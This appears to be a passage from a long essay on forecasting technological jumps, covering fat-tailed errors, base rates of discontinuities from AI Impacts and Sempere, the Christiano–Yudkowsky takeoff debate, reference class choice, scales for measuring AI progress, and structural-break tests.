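That is too quick a dismissal of fat tails, because the chance of a 25-sigma day depends on how fat they are. On a Student's t curve with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation, a 25-sigma day happens about once in 74,000 trading days, or 300 years. That is rare for any one bank, but it does happen to some bank. If the days were independent, two in a row would still have a chance of about one in five billion, so a fat tail alone doesn't make the claim believable.

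Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses such claims to test the assumed distribution. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed in 1998, at least two of its partners called the losses a "10 sigma" event. Taleb asks whether the losses were really that rare or the model used to measure them was wrong. One can answer this by using Bayes' rule, a formula for how far evidence should shift a belief, to compare a normal curve with the three-degree Student's t just described. A 10-sigma day is so much more likely under the Student's t that someone who started out a million to one in favour of the normal curve should end up more than ten trillion to one against it.

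A forecaster can learn much less about the curve from a moderate gap. A gap of at least 2.9 standard deviations is only about four times as likely on that fat-tailed curve as on the normal one. So forecasters usually can't find out that they chose a bad curve until the extreme event happens, when they have already relied on the curve.

Normal curves also understate how often large deviations occur outside finance. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from fields including medicine, particle physics and toxicology. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as frequent as a normal curve implies. The scientists who made these measurements had estimated their own uncertainty, and figures for the tonnage of old ships or the strength of early gunpowder are unlikely to be more reliable.

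Someone who doesn't trust any curve can use a limit like Cantelli's, but it is very loose. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a normal curve to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 2015 to 2022, with a mean of about 0.03% and a standard deviation of about 1.19%. A one-day fall of 15% would be 12.7 standard deviations below that mean. Under the normal curve, such a fall would practically never happen, while Cantelli's inequality, using the same mean and standard deviation, allows up to one or two a year.

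### When there is no standard deviation

Some distributions have tails so fat that the standard deviation stops being useful. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers information technology projects completed between 2002 and 2014, including 4,677 with both an estimated and an actual cost. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, but the mean was 1.8 and the standard deviation was 8.5. The worst case was a small job to customise a workflow, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times the estimate.

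The worst project lies 33 of those standard deviations from the mean, in a sample of fewer than 5,000. That one project accounts for nearly a quarter of the variance, and removing it lowers the standard deviation from 8.5 to about 7.5.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law described the tail well. For ratios above 2, the probability density is proportional to the ratio raised to the power −2.3. Among projects that at least double their budget, about one in 20 should therefore exceed 20 times their budget, and about one in 400 should exceed 200 times. Each further tenfold increase makes an overrun about 20 times rarer, whereas on a normal curve that factor would grow with each increase.

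A power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 has a finite mean but an infinite variance. Any sample from it has a standard deviation, but that figure doesn't converge as the sample grows, because new extremes keep pushing it up. A z-score therefore has no stable divisor, and Cantelli's inequality doesn't apply. The expected largest overrun grows with roughly the 0.77th power of the number of projects, so a sample ten times as large should have a worst overrun about six times as large. The worst overrun so far is therefore a poor guide to how large future ones could be.

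Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that these tails arise because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can spread to many. They simulated 5,000 projects of 300 components each, in which one random component ran over budget and passed the overrun on to every component linked to it. The resulting overruns also had a power-law tail. This shows that the mechanism could produce such tails, but they didn't test it on real projects.

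Farmer and Lafond, however, found little evidence of fat tails in their forecast errors. One reason may be that they work with logarithms, which turn a power-law tail into an exponential one with a finite standard deviation. Taking logarithms doesn't always produce a normal distribution, though. It would do so for the IT overruns only if they were lognormal, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fitted them much better. Another likely reason is that many technology costs are yearly figures for a whole industry, so a single failure or success has little effect on them.

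The check for fat tails was also not very sensitive. With only five past changes, the predicted errors already follow Student's t with four degrees of freedom, which has quite fat tails, so moderately fat-tailed shocks would be hard to notice. When Farmer and Lafond simulated fat-tailed shocks, the errors grew mostly at short horizons, where people usually measure a sudden jump.

### Series that only rise

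Costs can rise or fall, but the longest bridge and the fastest Atlantic crossing are series of records. *Records in a changing world* defines a record as an entry that exceeds all earlier ones. A series of records can only stay level or rise, so its forecast errors are lopsided. The forecast is a little too high in most years, when no one sets a record, and much too low when someone builds a longer bridge.

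A record, measured in logarithms, might stay level in eight years out of ten and rise by 0.50 in each of the other two. The average yearly change is then 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.21. If the record rises by another 0.50 the next year, that rise is 0.40 above the average, its z-score is 1.8, and the normal curve puts its probability at about 1 in 28, even though rises of that size occurred in two of the previous ten years. The same curve gives roughly a one-in-three chance of a fall, but a record cannot fall. Student's t is just as symmetrical and gives about 1 in 19, so it doesn't help much.

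Records also become less frequent even if the underlying process stays the same. Suppose people try something once a year, and the results vary at random with no trend. By symmetry, the best of the first n results is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the nth sets a new record is 1/n. The expected number of records after n tries is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, whatever the distribution of the results, or about three records in ten tries and five in a hundred. Forecasters who extrapolate the early rate of improvement will expect too much, and if they judge the next record against the later years, when records are rare, they will overestimate how unusual it is.

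The forecast interval may need to change too. According to *"Weather" Records*, an introduction to the statistics of extremes, if the underlying results drift steadily upward, the standing record should eventually rise at the same pace, with a spread that stays constant over time. In a random walk, the spread keeps growing. So if a metric is the best of many independent attempts around a steady trend, the random-walk formula makes a gap that opens over several years look more ordinary than it is. The normal curve can also make a single new record look rarer than it is.

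If a series is long enough, a forecaster can count past jumps instead of choosing a curve. In the Royal Navy's tonnage record, jumps of at least ten years occurred about once every 22 years, which is a direct estimate of how unusual HMS Britannia was. Counting reveals little about a jump larger than any in the series, because the count is zero.

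## How often do technologies depart sharply from their trends?

A single trend rarely contains enough large jumps to estimate how often they happen, so a forecaster has to pool many trends. The 38 trends that AI Impacts examined come from about 21 areas of technology and contain 88 jumps that each equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Only 63 events produced these jumps, because one event can affect several trends. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, was a jump in both how fast passengers could cross and how fast an army could have delivered a bomb.

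| Size of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| At least 10 years, and robust | 20 | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 (32%) |

The 14 jumps in the last row come from the ten developments that Grace lists as large and robust.

Of the 88 jumps, 68 aren't robust, but leaving them out removes only four of the 20 trends with jumps. A few trends contain many doubtful jumps. Four overlapping records of the tallest structures and two records of the Royal Navy's biggest warships supply at least 37 of the 88. The share of trends with a jump is therefore safer to quote than the average of 2.3 jumps per trend.

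Even in these trends, most progress came in ordinary steps. Large, robust jumps contributed 14% of a trend's total progress on average, and 38% in the trends that had at least one.

### Features and performance

AI Impacts also sorted its metrics by how closely they match what people want from a technology. A feature is a desirable characteristic that is only a small part of the technology's purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure is closer to the whole purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can gin in a day.

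| Kind of metric | Example | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product feature | Height of the tallest structure | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) |
| Technical feature | Energy of a particle accelerator | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Product performance | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 |
| Other kinds | Total number of books produced | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |

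One likely reason for the difference is that engineers can often improve a single feature a lot by giving up something else. The first nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but not clearly more per dollar. A measure closer to the technology's overall purpose includes more of what the engineers gave up. More people are also likely to be working to improve it already, which leaves fewer easy gains.

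The evidence for this pattern is thin. If product features and performance measures were equally likely to jump, a difference as large as 13 in 16 versus 2 in 6 would occur by chance about one time in 20. Several of the feature trends track the same buildings, so the evidence is weaker than that. The zero for performance measures also depends on leaving out the two doubtful early improvements to the cotton gin.

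### Why selection makes these figures an upper bound

AI Impacts began with developments that people already thought were abrupt. It found them through its own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others, some prompted by a bounty it offered in 2015. It then chose metrics for them, preferring those with good data. Its 32% figure is therefore at best an upper limit for an arbitrary trend.

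Two other features of the study lower the figure, so the limit is loose. AI Impacts examined some trends over only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside those periods. Its robustness test can also exclude real jumps when the earlier data are poor. For example, the price of books in England fell steeply after the invention of the printing press, but the earlier price trend is so unclear that AI Impacts couldn't say whether the fall was a substantial jump.

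*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts, 2018) called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low". AI Impacts had by then verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress on metrics that people cared about. It kept that wording in May 2020, a month after the last major update to its count of 88. A low base rate is compatible with that count, since jumps can be common among suspected cases and rare everywhere else, but the count alone can't show how rare they are.

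### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

Nuño Sempere, who made the lower estimate for the Great Eastern, tried to fill this gap. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps. For most of them he read the Wikipedia entry and used his judgement, without measuring anything. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the jumps "big" (24% of the sample), including those in printing, aviation, aluminium and nuclear technology.

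Sempere's method covers technologies with no usable data, which AI Impacts had to leave out, but it relies heavily on one person's opinion. He acknowledged that his interest in the subject might lead him to see too many jumps. To compare his sample with AI Impacts' figure, he guessed that a third of his 12 big jumps would turn out to be large and robust on closer study. That would be four of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%.

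A researcher from AI Impacts checked this guess against the technologies that both studies covered. Sempere listed seven of them as plausibly having a big jump, and AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in three of those seven. Applying that share to all 12 gives about five technologies in 50, or 10%. But seven cases are too few to estimate the share precisely, and three in seven is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 80%.

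The researcher also pointed out that some of Sempere's entries are much broader than others. Robotics contains many technologies, any of which might have jumped, while condoms are a single product. Sempere sorted his entries into broad and narrow groups and found big jumps in 24% of each group, although medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad one.

Other critics disputed individual cases. One accepted nuclear weapons and printing but thought petroleum needed a better metric. Oil consumption can jump when people switch from another fuel, even if their ability to heat their homes improves gradually. The transistor is also doubtful, and Sempere had marked it only as a possible case. He meant the type that made integrated circuits possible, which was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Another commenter cited data in which the number of computations a dollar could buy grew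 at almost the same rate before and after this type was invented in 1959.

A rough guess is thus that about one technology in ten has a large, robust jump at some point. This is well below AI Impacts' 32%, as expected, since the estimate comes from a list of technologies that was not selected for jumps.

### Jumps per year and jumps per record

Forecasters usually want the chance of a jump in the next decade, so they need a yearly rate. Sempere first measured how long each technology with a big jump had existed before the jump. The average was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1% a year. But people had been interested in flight and printing for many centuries, and apart from printing in 1450, none of his big jumps came before about 1850. He therefore left out printing and started counting in 1750, or when the technology began if that was later. The remaining 11 waits averaged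 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1% a year.

That 1% applies only to technologies that have a big jump, because the average excludes those that never had one. If every technology had a 1% chance each year, 63% would jump within a century, far more than the 24% Sempere found. He corrected for this by multiplying the 1% by his 10% estimate of the chance that a technology has a large, robust jump at all, which again gives 0.1% a year.

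AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and averaged them, which gave 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, or 0.1%. Pooling the years of all its metrics gave only about 0.02%, because long ancient records with few data points dominate the pooled figure. For example, if one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has one in 10,000, their rates average about 0.5% a year, but pooling gives two jumps in 10,100 years, or 0.02%.

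Forecasters can count new data points instead of years. In the average trend, 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. If a forecaster expects ten new data points in the coming decade, the chance that at least one is such a jump is 1 − 0.986<sup>10</sup>, or about 13%.

| Basis of the rate | Rate | Chance of a jump in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, all years pooled | 0.02% a year | 0.2% |
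| AI Impacts, average of the trends | 0.1% a year | 1% |
| Sempere, any technology | 0.1% a year | 1% |
| Sempere, a technology known to have a big jump at some point | 1% a year | 10% |
| AI Impacts, new data points | 1.4% per data point | 1.4% with one, 13% with ten |

The 1% and 13% forecasts come from the same 14 jumps. They differ because the forecaster who gives 13% expects a new record every year. For a trend with a new record about every 14 years, the two forecasts would roughly agree, since a 1.4% chance per record works out to 0.1% per year.

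Which rate to use depends on what causes jumps. If every serious attempt has some chance of producing a much better design, more attempts mean more jumps, and it makes sense to count jumps per record. If jumps depend on something slower, such as the discovery of a new physical effect, breaking records more often with existing methods doesn't make a jump more likely.

The rate per record is also a poor guide in fast-moving fields. If a field sets a record every month, this rate implies an 82% chance of a large, robust jump within ten years. But if a metric doubles every year, a jump equal to 100 years of progress means multiplying it by about 10<sup>30</sup>. Most of the large jumps in the count happened in records that were growing slowly. The 13% chance implied for a field that sets records every year is therefore probably much too high, even before allowing for how AI Impacts chose its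 trends.

All these rates are for a jump at any time, which is a much weaker claim than a jump at a particular stage. One of Sempere's critics used this point to defend a 5% chance of a jump around the time AI reaches human level, and considered it consistent with a 24% chance of a jump at some point in a field's history. Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump, with a 2% chance each year if AI has one at all, but said he had no principled way of making the adjustment.

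### When a breakthrough has weak forerunners

Most inventions have less capable predecessors, and people disagree about whether these make a breakthrough part of a continuous trend. MIRI (2021), an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, published the first part of a debate between its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI will transform the world suddenly or over several years. Christiano expects the slower course, partly because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and that version would have been quite impressive too.

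In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what such predecessors prove. Yudkowsky argued that people can always find them afterwards. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but it behaved very differently once it could. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but these weren't slower versions of it. Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that a predecessor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He said that no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year earlier.

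Christiano replied that he had no strong view on how much of a technology its predecessors contain. He was claiming that earlier systems will be able to do practically the same thing as the one that changes the world. On that view, the relevant evidence is how well the earlier systems did the job, and a list of shared components proves nothing either way.

When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion a week later, Christiano asked for any example, other than nuclear weapons, of a technology with the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky had in mind. He argued that innovations usually start small and become important only as they grow into industries. Yudkowsky offered the Wright Flyer. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and that this was also why so few people had been working on them.

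Yudkowsky added that someone could make even the atomic bomb appear to fit the trend by measuring destruction per dollar across the whole weapons industry. AI Impacts' rough cost figures partly support him. But a forecaster who relied on that measure would miss that a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

Christiano also examined a recent case, DeepMind's Go program AlphaZero. He estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year and that AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than a program from 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. He attributed at least two of those years to running on more powerful hardware, and thought the rating method exaggerated the gap. Even so, his estimate of the lead rose during the conversation from about five years to a final best guess of ten, which would just reach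 AI Impacts' threshold.

Christiano attributed much of this jump to money. Individual programmers had set the earlier standard in Go, and then a large laboratory took up the problem. He expects fewer such jumps where many organisations already spend heavily. AI Impacts found that performance measures jump less often than features. This supports his expectation only weakly, because it compares kinds of metric, not levels of spending.

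In another discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra explained why Christiano doesn't count the first flight as a break in trend. He expects smooth progress on measures that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, and almost nobody was trying to improve the height people could fly. Yudkowsky was unpersuaded: "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly." He doubted that anyone alive at the time could have predicted the flight by looking for profitable predecessors.

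AI Impacts treats such first appearances separately. Going from none of something to one counts as infinitely many years of progress under its formula, and this happens with every new product, even the first scooter of a particular brand. It argued that if a new invention did something important, a broader and older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would also jump. This is close to Christiano's position, but AI Impacts had not specifically searched history for technologies that were important from the start.

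The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic supports both sides, because anyone following aviation had plenty of warning, but it was a sudden leap to someone who followed only ocean liners. A critic of Sempere's study similarly asked whether progress in ships had been continuous from the perspective of the Aztecs or Tokugawa Japan. Sempere replied that he hadn't dismissed every jump that had predecessors. He had counted wartime radar as a big one, even though engineers went through several weaker versions.

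Christiano predicted that he and Yudkowsky would go on disagreeing. He expected that no measure people were already tracking would jump, but that Yudkowsky would point to new uses for AI that nobody had been measuring. Christiano would say that these uses weren't very valuable, or that they fitted a trend if it was traced backwards, and Yudkowsky would object that the trend had been made up in retrospect. They could avoid some of this disagreement by agreeing in advance on a metric and on how to extend its trend. AI Impacts' rates would then be relevant, but only if the metric already had past data, because the rates don't cover uses that nobody had thought to measure.

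## How much does the result depend on the reference class chosen?

Even if Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on a metric in advance, they would still have to choose which past cases to compare it with, and that choice can determine the result. The logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In it, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so his chance of benefiting from a move to Madeira is 10% if he is compared with other Englishmen and 90% if he is compared with other people with tuberculosis.

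Both records can be correct. If 100 of 1,000 Englishmen benefited, 900 of 1,000 tuberculosis patients benefited, and 50 people were in both groups, those 50 could all be among the Englishmen who benefited or all among the patients who didn't. The share of English patients who benefit could therefore be anything from zero to 100%, and probability theory can't narrow that range without data on people in both groups. This is the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes with different rates of the outcome, and the mathematics doesn't determine which class to use.

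In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A doctor who knows how English tuberculosis patients fared should use that record instead of the broader ones for English people and for tuberculosis patients. If nobody has collected it and the two broader records conflict, Reichenbach thought the doctor should draw no conclusion from them and should look for data on the overlap. People who forecast breakthroughs can rarely follow this advice, because the overlap often contains only the case they are trying to predict.

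The reference class problem affects frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class. Many philosophers think it affects only them, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects versions of the main alternatives, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief. Other versions seem to avoid it, but he thinks they leave it unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide decisions. So a forecaster who calls a 10% forecast a personal judgement still faces the problem and needs a reason for choosing 10%.

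The ideal reference class is so uniform that dividing it further never changes how often the outcome occurs. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), nobody could find or even verify such a class with finite data, because they would have to check every possible way of dividing the cases. The paper argues that forecasters who make many predictions at once have better prospects. If two classes give different forecasts for hundreds of house sales, for example, the sale prices will soon show which class predicts better. Breakthroughs provide far fewer outcomes for such a test. One researcher's comparison of AI Impacts' findings with Sempere's list of big jumps was based on seven technologies.

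### Metric, population and time window

A forecaster has to choose a metric, a set of past cases and a time period, and each choice can change the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress for a recent speed-up. Three gave strong evidence of one, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A forecaster who followed only the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, would have reported no departure from the trend.

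John Smith's problem arises again in choosing the population, since a new computerised signalling system is both a railway project and an IT project. The rail projects used for the Edinburgh tram forecast commonly overran. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' IT class, the typical project came in on budget, but a few overran enormously. A manager who uses the rail record will therefore add more for ordinary overruns and worry less about a rare disaster than one who uses the IT record.

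Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. Of AI Impacts' 38 trends, 53% had a jump of at least ten years. If the trends were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from roughly 35% to 70%. Two of the six product performance metrics had such a jump, and the interval for them would run from about 4% to 78%. A forecaster interested in performance would rather use the six, but they provide very little information.

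The time window can matter as much. In Farmer and Lafond's solar record, the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.136 a year from 1956 to 2013, but by only 0.10 a year over the last 33 years of that period. Extended to 2030, the shorter trend gives an expected price of about 15 cents and the longer one about 8 cents. A price of 15 cents in 2030 would be on the shorter trend but four and a half years behind the longer one.

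### The choice of scale

A forecaster can also keep the same data and change the scale. The earlier calculations for the hypothetical lamp counted doublings of brightness. The table repeats them for the same six years using raw brightness.

| Measure | Counting doublings | Using raw brightness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years ahead of trend | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Z-score | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Slope ratio | 1.5 | 9.4 |

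On the raw scale, even steady exponential growth looks like acceleration, because each doubling adds more than the last. In the lamp's early record, brightness roughly doubled every year, while the yearly gain in raw units grew from 74 to 1,807, which is a good reason to count doublings instead.

General AI capability has no physical unit, so a scale for it is harder to justify. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that people who say AI is speeding up need an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. School tests don't provide one. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

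Chess comes closer, because a given gap in Elo points implies the same odds of winning at any level, and being good at chess mostly means winning. Most work isn't a contest, though. If one AI model beat another in 99.9% of programming contests, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1, but Lewis doesn't think it would be a thousand times better at programming.

One popular measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by the research group METR. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, this update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. If progress is counted in doublings of the horizon, the update added 1.3, compared with 8.2 between a one-minute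 horizon and Opus 4.5.

Lewis finds the first description implausible. He suggests that the exponential growth may arise because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. He also found that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6% of METR's tasks it completes. The same results therefore give a fairly straight line when plotted as a test score and an exponential when plotted in minutes.

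The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many AI benchmarks, also rises in a nearly straight line. Its units depend on the assumption that, as models improve, scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. On one such curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Epoch's researchers found that a straight line with a floor and ceiling fitted about as well as the S-curve. Lewis considers the choice between those two shapes fairly minor because the overall picture stays much the same. He has more serious doubts that all benchmarks share one shape. Without that assumption, we can tell from the scores which models are better but not by how much.

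The choice of benchmarks may affect the acceleration that Epoch AI found. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate slightly better models from slightly worse ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. Many of them also test the multi-step reasoning at which newer models excel. He suggests that steady progress might look faster on these tests.

Lewis sees a similar problem in METR's tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter of them are single actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises the success rate for the whole job from 36% to 67%. The trend in scores steepens at about the time models move from the short tasks to the long ones. He admits that his evidence is far from conclusive, because it would also fit a real acceleration that the ECI measured correctly.

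Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that we can learn nothing real about AI from slopes and turning points unless the scores have natural units. If modelling assumptions set the units, they also help determine whether progress looks steady or accelerating.

### What readers replied

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that the ECI and METR's time horizons have a correlation of 0.85, and saw this as partial evidence that both measure something real. Lewis agreed, but said the correlation mainly supports claims about which models are better. A high correlation doesn't show that equal steps on one scale are equal steps on the other. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, even though the numbers rise steadily and the squares accelerate.

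Another reader wrote that almost everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis, and that revenue is a fairly good alternative. But the same reader added that if the revenue trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. So a natural unit doesn't make a trend safe to extend. A third reply said that temperature scales were also hard to establish, and that engineers manage by choosing the outcomes they care about and testing which measurements predict them.

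One reader asked for tests, such as recalculating the ECI with different curves or with only benchmarks older than the model being scored. Lewis guessed that the speed-up would survive different curves and shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. He wouldn't treat that result as proof of a real speed-up, but he would treat the speed-up's disappearance as much stronger evidence against one. That seems a little too protective of his explanation, because if the speed-up survived on older benchmarks, the sharper new ones could hardly be its main cause.

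Some measures avoid the problem because they use only the order of the results. For example, Sempere counted the years until other ships exceeded the Great Eastern in length. That count is the same whether the forecaster uses length in metres, its logarithm or any other scale that ranks longer ships above shorter ones.

### Looking at many metrics

Suppose a forecaster checks 20 independent metrics that are all exactly on trend, with yearly gaps that follow a normal curve. Each has a 2.3% chance of landing at least two standard deviations above its forecast. The chance that at least one does so is

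1 − 0.977<sup>20</sup> ≈ 37%

If the forecaster also counts surprises on the low side, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 37% to 61%. If they count only high surprises but estimate each trend from just ten yearly changes, still using a cut-off of two standard deviations, the heavier tails of Student's t raise the 37% to about 54%. Repeating the original search every year for ten years makes at least one false alarm almost certain. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 20 metrics at 5%, the forecaster would need a cut-off of 2.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for a single metric.

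Even with a single technology, an analyst who tries four metrics, three starting dates and two curves has 24 z-scores to choose from, and readers may see only the largest. The scores are closely related, so a false alarm is less likely than with 24 independent scores, but still more likely than with a single calculation.

Related metrics are also a problem because their errors tend to occur together. Suppose each of four metrics has a 5% chance of showing a speed-up when there is none. If they are independent, at least three will show a false speed-up about once in 2,100 cases. If all four have the same flaw, that could happen once in 20. Lewis's objection therefore matters for Epoch's finding of a speed-up in three of four metrics. If the ECI and the time horizon both switch to sharper tests at around the same level of ability, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

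### Reference class tennis

People who disagree can each choose a reference class that supports their view. In one online argument about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, a sceptic compared it with other things that promise eternal life, none of which has worked. Defenders compared it with heart transplants and CPR, which save people whom doctors would once have considered beyond help. The sceptic also compared superhuman AI with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, and put their success rate at zero. Others answered that the Industrial Revolution had produced a new world. A critic then put the scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, also with a success rate of zero, and called the exchange "reference class tennis".

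The critic thought that reference classes work well when the forecaster has a dozen examples that differ from the new case no more than they differ from one another. This test rules out many convenient comparisons, but a very mixed class can pass it too easily. Printing, aluminium and nuclear weapons have so little in common that almost any new technology would fit among them. The share of such a class that jumped is weak evidence about whether any one member will jump.

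Kokotajlo once urged people to use the outside view far more. In his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he instead recommends that they stop using the phrase and name the method they are using, such as reference class forecasting, extrapolating a trend, drawing an analogy or deferring to experts. Some readers objected to a ban, since people usually avoid a word to work out what they mean by it. A milder suggestion is to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that someone had to choose it.

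Kokotajlo's proposal would make it harder to present a loose analogy as a statistical forecast, but it wouldn't have ended the argument about cryonics, because both sides could accurately say they were using a reference class.

### Remedies and their limits

Forecasters can give up much of this freedom by writing down the metric, window, curve and threshold before the new data arrive. Naming one metric in advance lowers the chance of a false surprise in the example above from 37% to 2.3%. A forecaster who has already found a surprise by searching can still test it on the next year's data if they leave out the data that suggested it.

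Choosing a reference class in advance doesn't make it a good one. A forecaster who committed in 1900 to tracking the fastest Atlantic crossing would have seen no effect from aeroplanes until 1919. In AI, models soon score close to 100% on many benchmarks, so forecasters have to keep choosing new ones, often after learning what the latest models do well.

Another remedy is to combine classes. For a narrow class inside a broader one, a common formula is

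combined share = (n × narrow share + k × broad share) / (n + k)

where n is the number of cases in the narrow class and k is the weight given to the broad one, expressed as a number of cases. With k at 10, AI Impacts' six performance metrics (33%) and its full set of trends (53%) give a combined share of 45%. If there were 100 performance metrics with the same 33%, the answer would be 35%, because the narrow class would then deserve most of the weight. The right k depends on how much narrow classes usually differ from one another. Without many such classes to compare, the forecaster has to guess it.

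Combining separate forecasts also takes judgement. For a metric that sets a record every year, the rate per year and the rate per data point gave a 1% and a 13% chance of a large, robust jump within ten years. A simple average is 7%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 4%. Some statistical methods set the weights automatically, but those that assume exactly one class is right will eventually give that class nearly all the weight, even if a mixture would forecast better. Whichever rule the forecaster uses, reporting the 1% and the 13% along with the average is more informative than reporting the average alone.

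Evidence about the case itself can make the choice of starting class matter less. Suppose a laboratory reports a result that is ten times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten, which moves one forecaster from 1% to 9% and another from 13% to 60%, so they still disagree widely. If the result were a thousand times as likely, they would reach 91% and 99%, and their choice of class would hardly matter. Evidence that strong is rare before a breakthrough happens, and forecasters can easily count weaker evidence twice. For example, someone who chooses a class of heavily funded technologies because the new one is heavily funded shouldn't raise the forecast again because of the funding.

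## How can an isolated outlier be told from a lasting change of trend?

The lamp in the invented example gained 1.5 doublings in year 6, half a doubling more than expected from its record. That result is compatible with at least three futures. The table shows the lamp's total doublings since year 0 in each.

| | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Gap above the old trend in year 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
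| Old trend | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Outlier | 6.5 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Shift in level | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in slope | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

After an outlier, the series returns to its old trend. A shift in level raises every later value by the same amount but doesn't affect the growth rate. A change in slope widens the gap from the old trend every year. All three look the same in the year of the first unusual result, so no statistical method can tell them apart until more results arrive.

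A series of records never goes down, so an outlier in it looks like a jump followed by a plateau. The Great Eastern came close to this pattern, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

The forecaster's model of the trend can also determine part of the answer in advance. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, every shock, including a single large one, permanently shifts the level of the series, so the forecaster only has to determine whether the drift has changed too.

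### Testing for a break

Statisticians call a lasting change in level or slope a structural break. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for cases where the analyst knows the date beforehand, for example because a law changed that year. The analyst fits one straight line to the whole record and adds up the squared errors, S<sub>one</sub>. The analyst then fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up their squared errors, S<sub>two</sub>. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

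F = [(S<sub>one</sub> − S<sub>two</sub>) / k] / [S<sub>two</sub> / (n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of data points and k is the number of coefficients in each line, which is two (a level and a slope). If the lamp gains 1.5 doublings in each of years 6, 7 and 8, the squared errors sum to 0.956 with one line and 0.053 with two, so F is about 42. If there were no break in the trend, F would exceed 5.8 one time in twenty.

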